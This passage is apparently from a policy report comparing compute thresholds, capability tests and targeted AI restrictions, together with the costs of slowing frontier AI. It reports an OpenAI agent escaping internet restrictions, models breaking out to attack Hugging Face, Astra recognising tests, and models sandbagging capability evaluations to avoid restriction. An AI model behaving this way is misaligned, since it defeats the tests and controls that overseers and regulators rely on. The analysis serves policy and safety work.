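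OpenAI's pauses in 2026 come closest to a deliberate slowdown at the frontier. After the attack on Hugging Face, the company stopped some reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. *Path to Astra* reports that OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. On 20 September, an agent in another training run got past the company's internet restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI then said it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). It promised to resume only once it was confident in additional safeguards.

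The pauses show that a leading company can stop important training at short notice and survive commercially, but they provide little evidence of how much time a compute limit would gain. OpenAI halted particular kinds of work because its controls had failed, and did not reduce the number of chips it owned. Its competitors faced no matching limit, although Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks that summer. Nobody outside OpenAI knows what it would have built without the interruptions.

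## Rules that combine a compute threshold with a capability test

A *compute threshold* applies a rule to any model trained with more than a set number of operations. The rule need not cap compute, and may only require the developer to test the model. A *capability threshold* depends instead on what a model can do in tests, such as completing a cyber-attack without help. A rule that uses both could be much more selective than a general limit on compute, because it would restrict only the large models that turn out to be dangerous.

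### Compute selects the models and tests decide what follows

Heim and Koessler give compute thresholds and capability tests different roles, based on when each measurement is available and what it costs. A developer can estimate training compute before the run starts, and a cloud company can confirm the figure from its records of chip use without seeing the model. Capability tests come later, cost more and require access to the model, but they measure risk much more directly.

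Training compute is only loosely linked to risk. More compute usually lowers a model's loss, a lower loss usually brings better skills, and better skills usually make misuse more dangerous. But skills can jump while loss falls smoothly, and the danger also depends on how many people want to misuse the model and how well society can defend itself. Heim and Koessler therefore want compute alone to trigger fairly light duties, such as notifying the government, testing the model and securing its weights. The test results would then determine what heavier measures, if any, the developer must take. A developer whose large model proved harmless could drop its precautions.

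Regulators already use rough filters like this in other fields. The European Union's Digital Services Act puts extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union. A user count is easy to check and helps regulators decide where to look first, though it is a poor measure of how much harm a platform does.

A high threshold also exempts small developers. Heim and Koessler estimated that, at 2024 prices, the computing for a training run would cost about $7 million at 10<sup>25</sup> operations and $70 million at 10<sup>26</sup>. Few university laboratories could afford either. This protection weakens over time, though, because the computation a dollar buys has been doubling about every two years.

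Using compute only as a first filter has wide support. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI companies, endorses it in its *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), which warns that a compute threshold can miss small hazardous models and overload evaluators with large harmless ones. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues that it would be foolish to use compute alone to decide whether a company may release a model.

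### Does compute predict danger well enough?

Sara Hooker, a computer scientist, thinks current thresholds will probably fail even in this limited role. She points out in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that small models keep overtaking large ones. Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperforms BLOOM, an older model with 176 billion. On a public leaderboard of open models, the best scores among models of up to 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77% in two years.

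Much of that improvement came from better data and from techniques that add little to the compute count, such as training a small model on a larger one's answers. Letting a finished model reason for longer or use tools adds nothing to it. Hooker cites estimates that such techniques can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) still treats them as a basic weakness of thresholds.

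Hooker also objects that nobody can predict the scale at which a particular ability will appear, and that governments never justified their choices of 10<sup>25</sup> and 10<sup>26</sup>. Some systems combine several separately trained models, and the rules don't make clear whether to add up their compute. A developer could also have avoided President Biden's lower threshold for biology by keeping biological sequences below half of the training data.

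Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks because the comparisons between small and large models count parameters, and a small model trained on a lot of text can use as much compute as a large one trained on little. Heim and Koessler mainly reply that a developer would need better methods to keep the same capabilities with less compute. Better methods also help the companies with the most compute, so the largest runs should still tend to produce the strongest models. The *Safetywashing* study supports this argument because it found a close correlation between training compute and hazardous knowledge, although the models it tested were old and varied widely in size.

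Hooker's objection is stronger against a ban than against a filter, because a ban would block a harmless model that crossed the threshold, while a filter would only make the developer pay for some unnecessary tests. But compute is too coarse a measure to determine which safeguards a model needs. Any threshold low enough to cover both Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 would have treated them alike, although Opus 5 was far better at building exploits.

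Hooker would replace the fixed compute threshold with one that adjusts automatically to cover the same top share of each year's models, and would combine compute with other measures. This would keep the regulator's workload steady. However, because the threshold would rank models against each other, a model that can help someone build a weapon could fall below it as other models improve, even though it would still be dangerous.

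A fixed threshold has the opposite problem. If algorithms become 3 times as efficient each year, a result that took 10<sup>26</sup> operations in October 2023, when Biden set his threshold, would take about 3.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> three years later. That is a reason to lower the threshold, but Heim and Koessler also see reasons to raise it. Tests might show that models just above the threshold are harmless, or cheaper chips might bring so many developers above it that regulators can't oversee them all.

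### Thresholds in law and in company policies

The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, closely follows the two-stage design. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations poses systemic risk. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. A developer can argue that its model does not pose systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold. The Commission can also add a model below the threshold based on other evidence, such as its data or number of users, which partly answers Hooker's criticism.

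The Act counts compute used for pretraining, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data. Heim and Koessler would count only pretraining, because fine-tuning at the time added about 1% in most cases and 14% in the largest case they knew of, apart from one small robotics model. The choice between these methods matters more now that companies rely heavily on reinforcement learning, which Institute for Progress researchers call a key driver of recent progress.

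New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026) explains that the Act covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Developers must publish a report when they deploy a new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must also send the state a quarterly summary of the risks from using their models internally, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026).

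California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, also defines frontier models by a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations. It requires safety frameworks and protects whistleblowers, but allows 15 days to report an incident. Illinois will add independent audits in 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three state laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports.

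None of these laws caps training compute. A company can exceed either threshold a hundredfold if it files the required documents and manages the risks. The US federal government has had no such threshold in force since President Trump revoked Biden's order, which *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* calls the first real example of one.

The state laws leave much of the second stage to the companies, which decide in their own frameworks what safeguards each capability requires. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon among the companies whose policies cover AI systems that improve AI. But 80,000 Hours notes that each company sets its own capability thresholds, grades its own models and can change the thresholds whenever it likes. In 2025, OpenAI added a provision that it might relax its safety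 requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar protections.

The AI Incident Reporting Act, a federal bill introduced in June 2026, would write a capability trigger into law by requiring reports about internal models that have shown, without prompting, that they can materially accelerate or automate AI research. Existing rules miss much of what happens inside companies. The Institute for Progress says that neither California's law nor New York's would have required OpenAI to disclose that its models had broken out and attacked Hugging Face.

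### MacAskill's rule

In a note for Forethought, MacAskill proposes going further than these laws by prohibiting some training. An international project would have a monopoly on training runs that exceed a high compute threshold and aim to produce AI that can meaningfully automate machine-learning research or chip design, or create another potentially catastrophic technology, such as engineered pathogens. Companies could still train a very large model for cancer screening or forecasting.

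Requiring both conditions greatly reduces false alarms but lets more dangerous models through. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the compute threshold catches 90% of dangerous training runs and wrongly flags 20% of harmless ones, while a check on the runs' purpose catches 80% and wrongly flags 10%. If the two make mistakes independently, a rule requiring both conditions catches 72% of dangerous runs (0.9 × 0.8) and wrongly restricts 2% of harmless ones (0.2 × 0.1). A rule requiring either condition would catch 98% of dangerous runs and wrongly restrict 28% of harmless ones.

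MacAskill describes two versions. In one, a company needs permission for every run above the threshold. It gets permission if the authorities trust it, it accepts oversight, and it agrees not to try to meaningfully improve the automation of AI research. In the other, nobody needs permission, but it is illegal to make a system above the threshold that meaningfully improves that automation. He considers the permission version more restrictive but less risky.

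Permission also depends largely on what a company is trying to do, while the prohibition depends on what its model can do. A company could honestly promise not to aim at automated research and achieve it anyway, because programming skill, which companies develop for ordinary customers, makes up much of the ability to do AI research.

MacAskill thinks either version is enforceable without a precise definition of the forbidden capability. Only a handful of companies can afford such large runs, so the international project could watch them closely. It could test models at regular intervals during training or place supervisors inside the companies. Companies could earn large profits legally from other kinds of AI, and one that cheated would risk exposure by whistleblowers, a ban on further training and even prison sentences for those responsible. He compares the rule to the law against financial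 fraud, which works even though no statute lists every way of committing fraud.

The comparison with fraud is useful but limited. Courts can develop the meaning of fraud case by case because each case does limited damage. If the danger is a rapid loss of control, the first serious violation may cause the harm the rule is meant to prevent. MacAskill may also underestimate the temptation to cheat, since a model that does AI research would help a company build better products of every other kind. His argument that a few companies can be closely supervised is therefore stronger than his argument that they have little incentive to cheat.

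Supervision is less effective against the two risks that MacAskill concedes. The first is that the rule omits a dangerous capability, which a company could then legally develop at any scale. The second is that someone fine-tunes a permitted model into a prohibited one. Developers can make this harder for third parties by keeping the weights private, but a general coding model may need little extra training to become a useful AI researcher. MacAskill accepts that these problems could be too hard to solve, but he thinks a small increase in danger could be worth it for AI that helps people forecast events, analyse policies or negotiate treaties.

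### Why AI research gets special treatment

MacAskill gives priority to AI's ability to do AI research because it could bring every other capability sooner. Once AI systems can do all of this research, he expects progress to accelerate so sharply that society moves quickly from easily controlled systems to ones that may be very hard to control. A small lead over rivals could also become decisive. Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion* gives two of the reasons for expecting this acceleration. Companies could run far more automated researchers than there are leading human ones soon after such systems exist, and improving software doesn't require new factories.

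How close companies are to fully automating AI research is disputed. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) describes AI systems as an increasingly integral part of research at leading AI companies, which some observers take as evidence that full automation is coming. In *Should we pace AI self-improvement*, Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress cite a simple forecast by METR that AI will do more than 99% of AI research tasks by 2032. They caution that shortages of compute or data could keep progress at its present rate even then.

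There is no agreement that today's partial automation of AI research has sped up AI progress. Anthropic's measurements suggest its Mythos models set a new, faster trend, but Epoch AI's independent index showed no recent acceleration as of August 2026. Anyone setting a capability threshold for AI research would have to decide which of these measurements to use.

Automating AI research could also weaken oversight. If models do most of the research, people may understand less about how the next model was developed, and a model with unintended goals could undermine the safeguards on its successor. These risks would exist even if progress did not accelerate, so they are a separate reason to restrict automated research.

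### Restricting the use and leaving the skill alone

The AI Futures Project proposes a rule that would let companies use a model to conduct or assist AI research only if the model had finished training at least nine months earlier. Companies wouldn't have to make their models worse at AI research, and customers could use the newest model straight away.

The effect depends on how fast AI is improving. If METR's time horizon doubles every seven months, as in the older trend, a nine-month-old model can handle tasks about 40% as long as those the newest model can handle. If it doubles every 89 days, as in the more recent trend, that falls to about an eighth. The rule therefore imposes little delay if progress is slow and a great deal if it is explosive. The AI Futures Project hopes that people who doubt progress will be explosive will accept the rule because they should expect it to cause little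 delay.

The group's modelling suggests that progress under the nine-month rule would be faster at first than under the group's proposed limits on research compute, but slower once models became more capable. The rule would also delay the point at which a model could sabotage research or shape its successor to share its own goals. The public would usually get a model before the company's researchers could use it, so society would have time to notice what it can do.

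Auditors would have to decide whether work counts as AI research. That is easier than predicting a model's abilities before training, but hard cases would be common, since an engineer who speeds up a service for customers may also speed up experiments. The AI Futures Project would ideally exempt testing, monitoring and safety research, but would drop the exemptions if companies abused them. The rule would also need to specify whether fine-tuning restarts the nine months. If fine-tuning doesn't restart them, a company could keep adding new skills to an old model.

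If a rule only limits use, the capability still exists. Someone who stole the newest model could immediately use it for AI research, and so could a country outside the agreement. MacAskill's rule would reduce that danger by keeping the skill out of companies' models, but only if companies can do that without ruining the models for programmers. Restricting use is more selective today because it doesn't depend on separating AI research skill from programming skill, which overlap heavily.

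### Shifting resources after a threshold

The Institute for Progress proposes waiting for evidence of danger before redirecting companies' work. Experts would first specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks, and how much of that research is too much. If a company passed that threshold, the government would encourage it to move computing power and staff into serving customers, building applications such as AlphaFold, or making models safer and society more resilient.

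Unlike the AI Futures Project's fixed shares of compute, this reallocation would happen only after a threshold had been passed. The institute suggests that AI could go on improving much faster than it does today, but it wants to prevent a jump as large as the one to Claude Mythos every week or every day.

The plan is far from ready to use. The institute recommends that CAISI, the US government's testing centre, work with AI companies and outside evaluators to draw up guidelines that set the risk thresholds, the human oversight required at each stage and the steps for moving resources. It also recommends giving CAISI at least $84 million a year. The institute does not claim that current automation justifies triggering the plan, and it does not specify how strong the incentives to move resources should be.

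Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, set five tests for any such intervention. It should target only work that could do serious, irreversible harm, and it should be worth having even if the danger never appears. It should not slow the spread of existing AI, put cautious companies or countries at a disadvantage, or create a regulator that is easy to misuse. A cap on all large training runs would fail the first test, and a vague threshold enforced at an official's discretion might fail the last.

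The recommendation to identify thresholds in advance is sensible because people who disagree about the future can still agree on a rule. Someone who thinks AI will never automate research can accept a restriction that applies only if it does. But the agreement may break down once the capability is measured, particularly if the result is ambiguous and companies have billions of dollars at stake.

### One coding model under each rule

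These rules would apply differently to a strong general coding model. Suppose a large American company plans to train one with 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations and sell it to software firms in New York and Europe. The computing would cost about $210 million at Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices. The finished model can run machine-learning experiments with little help, though the company didn't train it specifically to do so.

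The company also makes a smaller model, trained partly on the large one's answers. It uses 5 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations in total and is nearly as good at programming.

| Rule | Large model | Smaller model |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The company notifies the Commission, tests the model and manages the risks | Below the threshold, but the Commission could add it |
| New York's RAISE Act | The company publishes its framework and a report on the model | Below the threshold |
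| MacAskill's permission version | The company needs approval and must agree not to pursue automated AI research | Below any threshold set near current law |
| MacAskill's prohibition version | Illegal if it meaningfully improves the automation of AI research | Below any threshold set near current law |
| Nine-month rule | On sale at once, but the company's AI researchers must wait | The same |
| Shift of resources | On sale at once; the company's research changes only if its automation passes a risk threshold | Could count towards the same threshold |

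The existing laws would let the company release both models if it did the work they require. Only MacAskill's rules could stop the large one. Under the permission version, officials might refuse before the company had spent anything, or approve the run on condition that it left out training on research tasks. Under the prohibition, the company might spend $210 million and then learn that it could not legally keep the model. It would probably ask for an informal ruling first, which would make the two versions more alike in practice.

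Requiring a high compute count is a weakness of MacAskill's rule because it exempts the smaller model, however good that model is at AI research, unless the authorities also regulate models trained on a larger model's answers. The nine-month rule covers both models because it depends on a model's age. For AI research, age looks like the better trigger, although it does not address misuse by customers.

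### When the tests can't be trusted

Every rule that relies on a capability threshold needs a test that can detect the capability. A high score is good evidence that a model has a skill, since a model is unlikely to break into a simulated network, for example, by chance. A low score is much weaker evidence that the skill is missing, because the testers may have given the model poor tools or too little time. Heim and Koessler therefore want evaluators to fine-tune a model and try other enhancements before deciding what it can't do. The ESM-2 study shows the danger of skipping this step, since a little retraining undid the filter.

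A test also can't distinguish between models that reach its maximum score. GPT-6 Astra took control of the Zero Energy network in every completed run, so a stronger model could not have scored higher on that measure. A threshold above that level would need a harder test, which evaluators would have to build before the next model arrived.

Models also increasingly recognise tests, which is a more awkward problem. According to 80,000 Hours, the researchers who ran safety tests on Astra found that about half the time it could tell it was being tested. When they told Astra that someone was reading its written reasoning, it wrote much less. They told OpenAI that they could not determine whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. The suspicions that Mythos 5.2 voiced in Anthropic's tests raise the same problem.

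Tests of behaviour suffer most when a model can recognise a test, because a model that behaves well when it detects one may behave differently in real use. It can still show its full ability on a hard programming problem, so the figure for Astra does not mean that half of its capability scores were false. Capability scores become misleading if a model deliberately does badly, which evaluators call *sandbagging*. 80,000 Hours reports that researchers have caught models doing this after the models worked out that a high score would prevent their release, which is the situation a capability threshold creates.

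As a hypothetical example, suppose that 20 of every 100 large models have a dangerous skill and that a test finds it in 90% of them, with no false alarms. Of the 82 models that pass, 2 are dangerous, or about 2%. If half of the dangerous models detect the test and hide the skill, the test catches only 9 of the 20, so 91 models pass and 11 of them are dangerous, or about 12%. The regulator would see fewer alarms and might conclude that models had become safer.

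Companies also have a motive to train their models to underperform on capability tests, because a low score would spare them a restriction. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could catch this by fine-tuning the model on AI research tasks to bring out a hidden skill, and by using other AI systems to search the company's records for signs of such training. Both methods require deep access to the company, which current US state laws don't give to outside evaluators.

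Unlike capability tests, compute thresholds miss small dangerous models, include large harmless ones and become less accurate as algorithms improve. But a model's behavior can't change its compute count, and a regulator can check a company's figure against its chips and electricity use. The errors in a compute count are also easier to anticipate. Regulators can estimate how quickly algorithms improve and lower the threshold to compensate, but nobody has a comparable correction for a model that hides what it can do.

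When a large model passes its tests, Heim and Koessler would let its developer drop the precautions that the compute threshold triggered. That is reasonable if the tests include fine-tuning and independent evaluators trust the results. If the evaluators say they can't tell whether the model is safe, as Astra's reportedly did, it makes more sense to keep the precautions until they can.

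## What each approach costs in lost benefits and what it leaves uncovered

Researchers describe a strong data filter by how much computation it wastes on one subject, and a strong compute limit by how many chips it takes away. Converting both measures into years of delay shows how much benefit is lost under each approach.

### A filter and a freeze, in years

If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, a model that learns one subject 7,000 times less efficiently falls behind on that subject by

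ln(7,000) ÷ ln(15) ≈ 3.3 years

Rathi and Radford reported that removing medical tokens from training data caused a 7,000-fold compute slowdown in learning medicine. With a slowdown that large, a filtered model knows as much about the subject as an unfiltered frontier model did 3.3 years earlier. Removing whole documents caused a 30-fold slowdown, equivalent to 1.3 years. The token filter did little harm to other subjects.

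| Measure | Delay to the hazard | Delay to everything else |
|---|---|---|
| Token filter that nobody gets round | 3.3 years | Almost none |
| Document filter that nobody gets round | 1.3 years | Almost none |
| Either filter, if a rival publishes an unfiltered model six months behind the frontier | At most 6 months | Almost none |
| Either filter on an open-weight model, if an attacker has the right text | Days | Almost none |
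| Worldwide freeze on training compute | 2.5 years | 2.5 years |

The bottom row assumes that the hazard and the benefits both need 100 times today's effective compute, and that algorithms improve 3-fold a year.

These figures are only illustrative. They assume that results from small models hold at the frontier, that filtering affects dangerous biology as it affects medicine, that every leading developer uses the filter, and that a model's skill at predicting text reflects its ability to do harm. The 7,000-fold figure is itself an extrapolation. The figures may also understate the filter's effect. Rathi and Radford's filters worked better on larger models, so a filtered series of models might need more than 3.3 years to reach the level that unfiltered ones have today.

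Selectivity depends less on these assumptions than the delay does, because it is a ratio of two delays and the growth rate cancels out. In the Wikipedia experiment by Shilov and colleagues, the weak filter set biology back by about 13 months and neighbouring subjects by 10 days, a selectivity of about 41. The strict filter set biology back by 14 months and neighbouring subjects by 5 months, a selectivity of about 3.

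The long delays in the top two rows last only while the weights stay private and nobody offers a comparable model without the filter. The six-month figure for a rival's model is within the lag the UK AI Security Institute measured for hacking, and the lag for biology could differ. The 2.5-year figure for a freeze assumes that China takes part and that the hazard needs a large model.

A freeze would also make a filter last longer. With effective compute growing only 3-fold a year, a 7,000-fold gap would take 8.1 years to close instead of 3.3.

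### Benefits that targeted limits preserve

General limits on compute would delay some benefits that could help people deal with dangerous AI. In his note for Forethought, MacAskill worries that AI will speed up technological change much more than it speeds up human thought, so that the people in charge can't keep up. Before that happens, he wants AI for forecasting, policy analysis, ethical deliberation, negotiation and rapid teaching, which he calls "artificial wisdom". Ideally, he says, AI would become as superhuman at these tasks as computers already are at chess before anyone builds more general or more dangerous systems.

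MacAskill suggests that governments pay for this work through grants, prizes and promises to buy systems that reach a set standard. He also thinks countries outside an international project would have less reason to race if they could still use most advanced AI. Some abilities are worth sharing even with a rival, because both sides gain if each has AI that is good at finding treaties that benefit everyone.

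The argument depends on whether a company can build an excellent policy adviser without also building an excellent AI researcher. A good adviser has to weigh evidence, plan ahead and understand technical subjects, and a model with those abilities would probably be useful in an AI laboratory too. Chess programs are a poor guide because they only play chess. Carlsmith has similar doubts about Aguirre's plan to build AI tools instead of systems that are highly capable, general and autonomous. He thinks narrower tools could provide many of the same benefits, but expects the plan to sacrifice more than Aguirre hopes. A rule that restricts only how companies use their models, such as the nine-month rule, avoids this problem because the public can still use the newest model for advice.

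Within the restricted subject, a targeted limit can block as much beneficial work as a freeze. A model that is 3.3 years behind on a family of viruses is equally behind on vaccines against them. Tiered access can restore some of the lost benefit. It suits vaccine research fairly well because there are few laboratories and they are already used to security checks. It works much less well for software repair, because many people maintain software and they may not have time to apply for access during an attack.

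Training a filtered model to help only with the protective side of a subject is also difficult. Rathi and Radford found that their filtered models could easily distinguish medical text from other text but did poorly at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease. A company could therefore train such a model to refuse medical questions in general, but would have difficulty training it to answer some kinds and refuse others. A vaccine designer's questions resemble a weapon designer's much more closely than neurology questions resemble infectious disease questions.

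Most of the users a cautious classifier blocks mean no harm. A general limit on compute doesn't block individual requests, but it does deprive people of models that companies would otherwise have built. Those losses are harder to see, because a scientist knows when a request is refused but nobody can identify the patient an unbuilt model would have helped. Complaints are therefore a poor measure of which policy sacrifices more benefits.

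### What a general brake delays

The benefits lost through general limits on compute depend on how much people can still do with existing models. 80,000 Hours argues that today's models alone could transform science, medicine and the economy. Mint's *Data-centre slowdown*, an opinion column, makes the same point about business, where adoption is slow and few firms can make full use of the most advanced models. The columnist's bank, for example, still has no chatbot that can sort out a problem with a transfer. If this is right, a pause in training would sacrifice few benefits at first and more each year, as people ran out of new uses for old models.

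A ban on new data centres would give up more of AI's benefits than a cap on training, because it would also limit how many people could use existing models. Fist and colleagues worry that public anger at the disruption AI causes could lead to badly reasoned measures of this kind.

Opponents of a slowdown often point to medicine, but a cap on training frontier models would still allow wider use of AI in healthcare. Townhall's *If Whoever Wins AI Wins, Why Are We Preventing It From Reaching* (2026), another opinion column, cites an estimate that broader use could save American healthcare $200 billion to $360 billion a year. It also notes that US regulators had authorised 1,614 medical devices that use AI by June 2026. Many of these devices do a single job, such as spotting a heart attack on an electrocardiogram, and probably need far less computing power than any proposed limit.

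A comment on *The costs of caution* argues that if the danger comes from large language models and the medical progress comes from other kinds of AI, society can be careful with language models without delaying medicine. Specialised biological models fit that description, since a compute limit that doesn't cover a small model for designing pathogens also doesn't cover a small model for designing drugs. But the two kinds of AI are not fully separate. Townhall mentions an OpenAI case study in which scientists used a general-purpose frontier model to look for antibiotics.

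*Must AI cure cancer?* reports early figures from a Goldman Sachs analysis of roughly 100 drug candidates that companies developed with AI. Their overall success rate was about 10%, compared with about 6% historically, and most of the improvement came in the early stages of human trials. If that difference held for future candidates, AI would add about four successful drugs for every 100 candidates.

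That figure doesn't measure the benefits lost by slowing AI. The candidates came from AI that already exists, and the companies using it may have chosen easier targets than the historical average. A two-year delay to better models might delay the drugs they help discover by two years, but because developing a drug takes 10 to 15 years, most patients would not feel the effect until the late 2030s or later.

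### Counting the lives lost to delay

Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) gives by far the largest estimates of the harm from delay. About 62 million people die each year, and Bostrom argues that a safe superintelligence could eventually prevent most of those deaths. A year's delay could therefore lead to at most about 62 million deaths that the technology would have prevented. If it prevented only one death in ten (an invented figure), a year's delay would lead to about 6 million.

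Bostrom's simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average. If medicine kept everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, they would have about 1,400. With a probability *x* that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any *x* below about 97%, but the result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the same calculation would give (1 − x) × 60 > 40, and the acceptable risk would fall to 33%.

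The choice is about timing, because safety research can reduce the risk while people wait. In Bostrom's more detailed models, the best delay is usually a few years at most. He expects safety research to advance fastest once researchers can study the finished system, so he often recommends developing it quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before deploying it widely. This plan is nearly the opposite of an early freeze on compute. It also requires a company to keep a possibly catastrophic system secure during the pause, and OpenAI's models have already broken out of a test environment.

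Critics object to counting only people alive today. Carlsmith considers it a glaring moral omission to ignore future generations when the whole future of humanity is at risk, and Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the case for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom's paper, *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, leaves future generations for later work. In an online discussion of the paper, one critic expected people to quote its calculations as a general case for accelerating AI. The reply was that concern for existing people is only one part of a sensible overall view.

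Carlsmith works out how quickly safety has to improve for a delay to be worthwhile. About 0.75% of people die each year, and he puts the risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at 0.1% a year. Even if superintelligence eliminated both risks, waiting another year would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk from AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage points, depending on the weight given to future generations. Bostrom uses an annual death rate of 2.5%, based on an assumed 40 remaining years of life, which makes waiting look worse. Carlsmith thinks that rate is too high.

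On Carlsmith's figures, a few years of delay are easy to justify if the danger is serious and researchers use the time well. Several decades are much harder to justify, because the easiest safety improvements will probably come first. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* replies that only short-term effects are predictable enough to guide policy. But that principle also counts against medical benefits that depend on centuries of extra life, which leaves nearer and smaller estimates, such as those for drug development, as the best guide to what people would lose.

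*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* measures lost benefits in services to AI customers instead of lives. In its model, a company first puts all its computing power into safety research, then develops AI at the original speed. A company that starts a year late can repeat the original research with an eighth of its compute instead of half, because its compute quadruples in that year. Under one version of this policy, customers lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years, and the chance of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed. If safety research is as productive as the scenario assumes, a version with 7.5 months of safety work reduces the loss to 4.1%.

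The five-year average hides a severe early loss, because customers get nothing for the first two years under the 13% policy. The policy would therefore shut down existing products, which most slowdown proposals keep running. The probabilities also come from the AI Futures Project's judgments, not data. The calculation is most useful for showing why a temporary delay can sacrifice few benefits if the chip supply keeps growing. A limit on chip production would remove that advantage.

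Restricting automated AI research is a targeted measure, but it could also delay benefits, as general compute limits do. If automated AI research would bring every later advance sooner, restricting it would delay cancer drugs as well as dangerous systems. Filtering virology out of a chatbot would not cause this broad delay.

### Hazards that nobody has listed

A targeted restriction can delay only the hazards that someone has thought to restrict. Bostrom lists several ways systems close to human level could make the world more dangerous: new biological weapons, swarms of autonomous drones, damage to politics and public understanding, and crises that lead to a major war. Of these, most targeted proposals address only biological weapons. Regulators could restrict the others too, but dangers that nobody has noticed would remain uncovered.

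*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* argues that this uncertainty calls for conservative limits on AI as a whole, set low enough to stop development before anyone trains a dangerous system. A low limit also leaves a margin for sudden discoveries. The transformer, the network design behind modern language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary algorithmic progress in one step. Another discovery of that size could suddenly make a limit set just below the danger level too high to prevent dangerous training.

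How much this matters depends on how much of the danger the list covers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that targeted restrictions remove 80% of the risk from listed hazards and that general limits on compute remove 40% of all risk. The targeted restrictions then do better only if the list covers more than half of the total risk. Someone who mainly fears terrorists using chatbots will probably think it covers a large share, while someone who mainly fears superintelligence will think it covers almost none.

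People worry about superintelligence mainly because it might be *misaligned*, meaning that it pursues goals its developers didn't intend. Targeted restrictions can make it harder for such a system to cause particular kinds of harm. For example, a system that has never learned virology will have more trouble making a virus, though it could still read the papers that were left out of its training data. But the restrictions don't change the system's goals, and a system that can plan, write software and persuade people has many other ways to cause harm.

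General limits on compute postpone such systems, but the extra time is valuable only if people use it. Carlsmith thinks its most important use is research on keeping AI under control, much of it done by AI. That research needs chips and capable models, so very strict limits would slow the research they were meant to allow time for.

General limits on compute also do nothing about dangerous models that people already have. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* separates the danger of advancing to a stronger model from the danger of having a model in use, which builds up month by month. Slowing down adds months of exposure to existing models, and it makes each advance safer only if safety research improves in the meantime. Targeted measures such as screening DNA orders and vetting customers can reduce the danger during those months, so they are still worth having alongside compute limits.

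Slowing all technology could also delay defences. A paper quoted in *AI acceleration* argues that faster progress usually lowers existential risk in the long run, because it brings vaccines and other protections sooner and makes societies rich enough to spend more on safety. That is a good reason to speed up defences but a weaker one to speed up frontier AI, because dangerous systems could arrive before the protections against them.

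### How restraint can backfire

Carlsmith thinks a wiser world would slow AI for at least several years, but he warns that real attempts could do more harm than good, and he worries most that they could concentrate power. Within a country, a regulator can approve AI systems without controlling them, as aviation regulators approve aircraft without building them. No comparable neutral body exists between rival countries. To judge whether an American model was safe, international inspectors might need to see secrets that the United States would expect to leak to China.

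Governments might solve that problem by putting all advanced AI into one shared project, or one country might impose the rules on everyone else by force. Either way, a few people would control an extremely powerful technology. Carlsmith suggests dividing oversight among independent bodies and setting a date when their powers expire. He also accepts that an unrestrained race could concentrate power, and that a slower pace would give countries time to strengthen their checks and balances.

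His other main worry is that democracies would lose ground to authoritarian states. He cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given result halves every eight months. At that rate, a country that ignored a pause could catch up with the paused leader in just over two years with a tenth of the leader's compute, or in about four and a half years with a hundredth. A pause could also leave an overhang, provoke a political backlash without making anyone safer, or prolong the time humanity faces other dangers without AI's help. *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative* adds the risk of conflict between great powers.

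A worldwide limit on compute is more vulnerable to most of these problems than a company's own data filter, because the limit needs rivals to cooperate and gives them a strong reason to cheat.

But targeted restrictions can concentrate power too, in the international project under MacAskill's rule or in the companies and governments that control tiered access. Some targeted rules would also need closer surveillance than general limits on compute. Inspectors can count chips without knowing much about researchers' ideas, but to enforce a ban on automated AI research they would have to examine the research itself. Carlsmith considers the surveillance needed to rule out secret work on algorithms much more frightening than monitoring compute.

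The risk that a rule will backfire depends mostly on who has to enforce it and how closely they have to monitor compliance. Restrictions on virology data carry fairly little of this risk. A worldwide ban on automated AI research could be as risky as general limits on compute, or riskier.

### The four hazards side by side

The ratings below are judgments based on the evidence for each hazard. The "durability" and "benefit lost" ratings apply to a targeted restriction.

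| Hazard | Separability | Durability | Benefit lost | Coverage by a compute brake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
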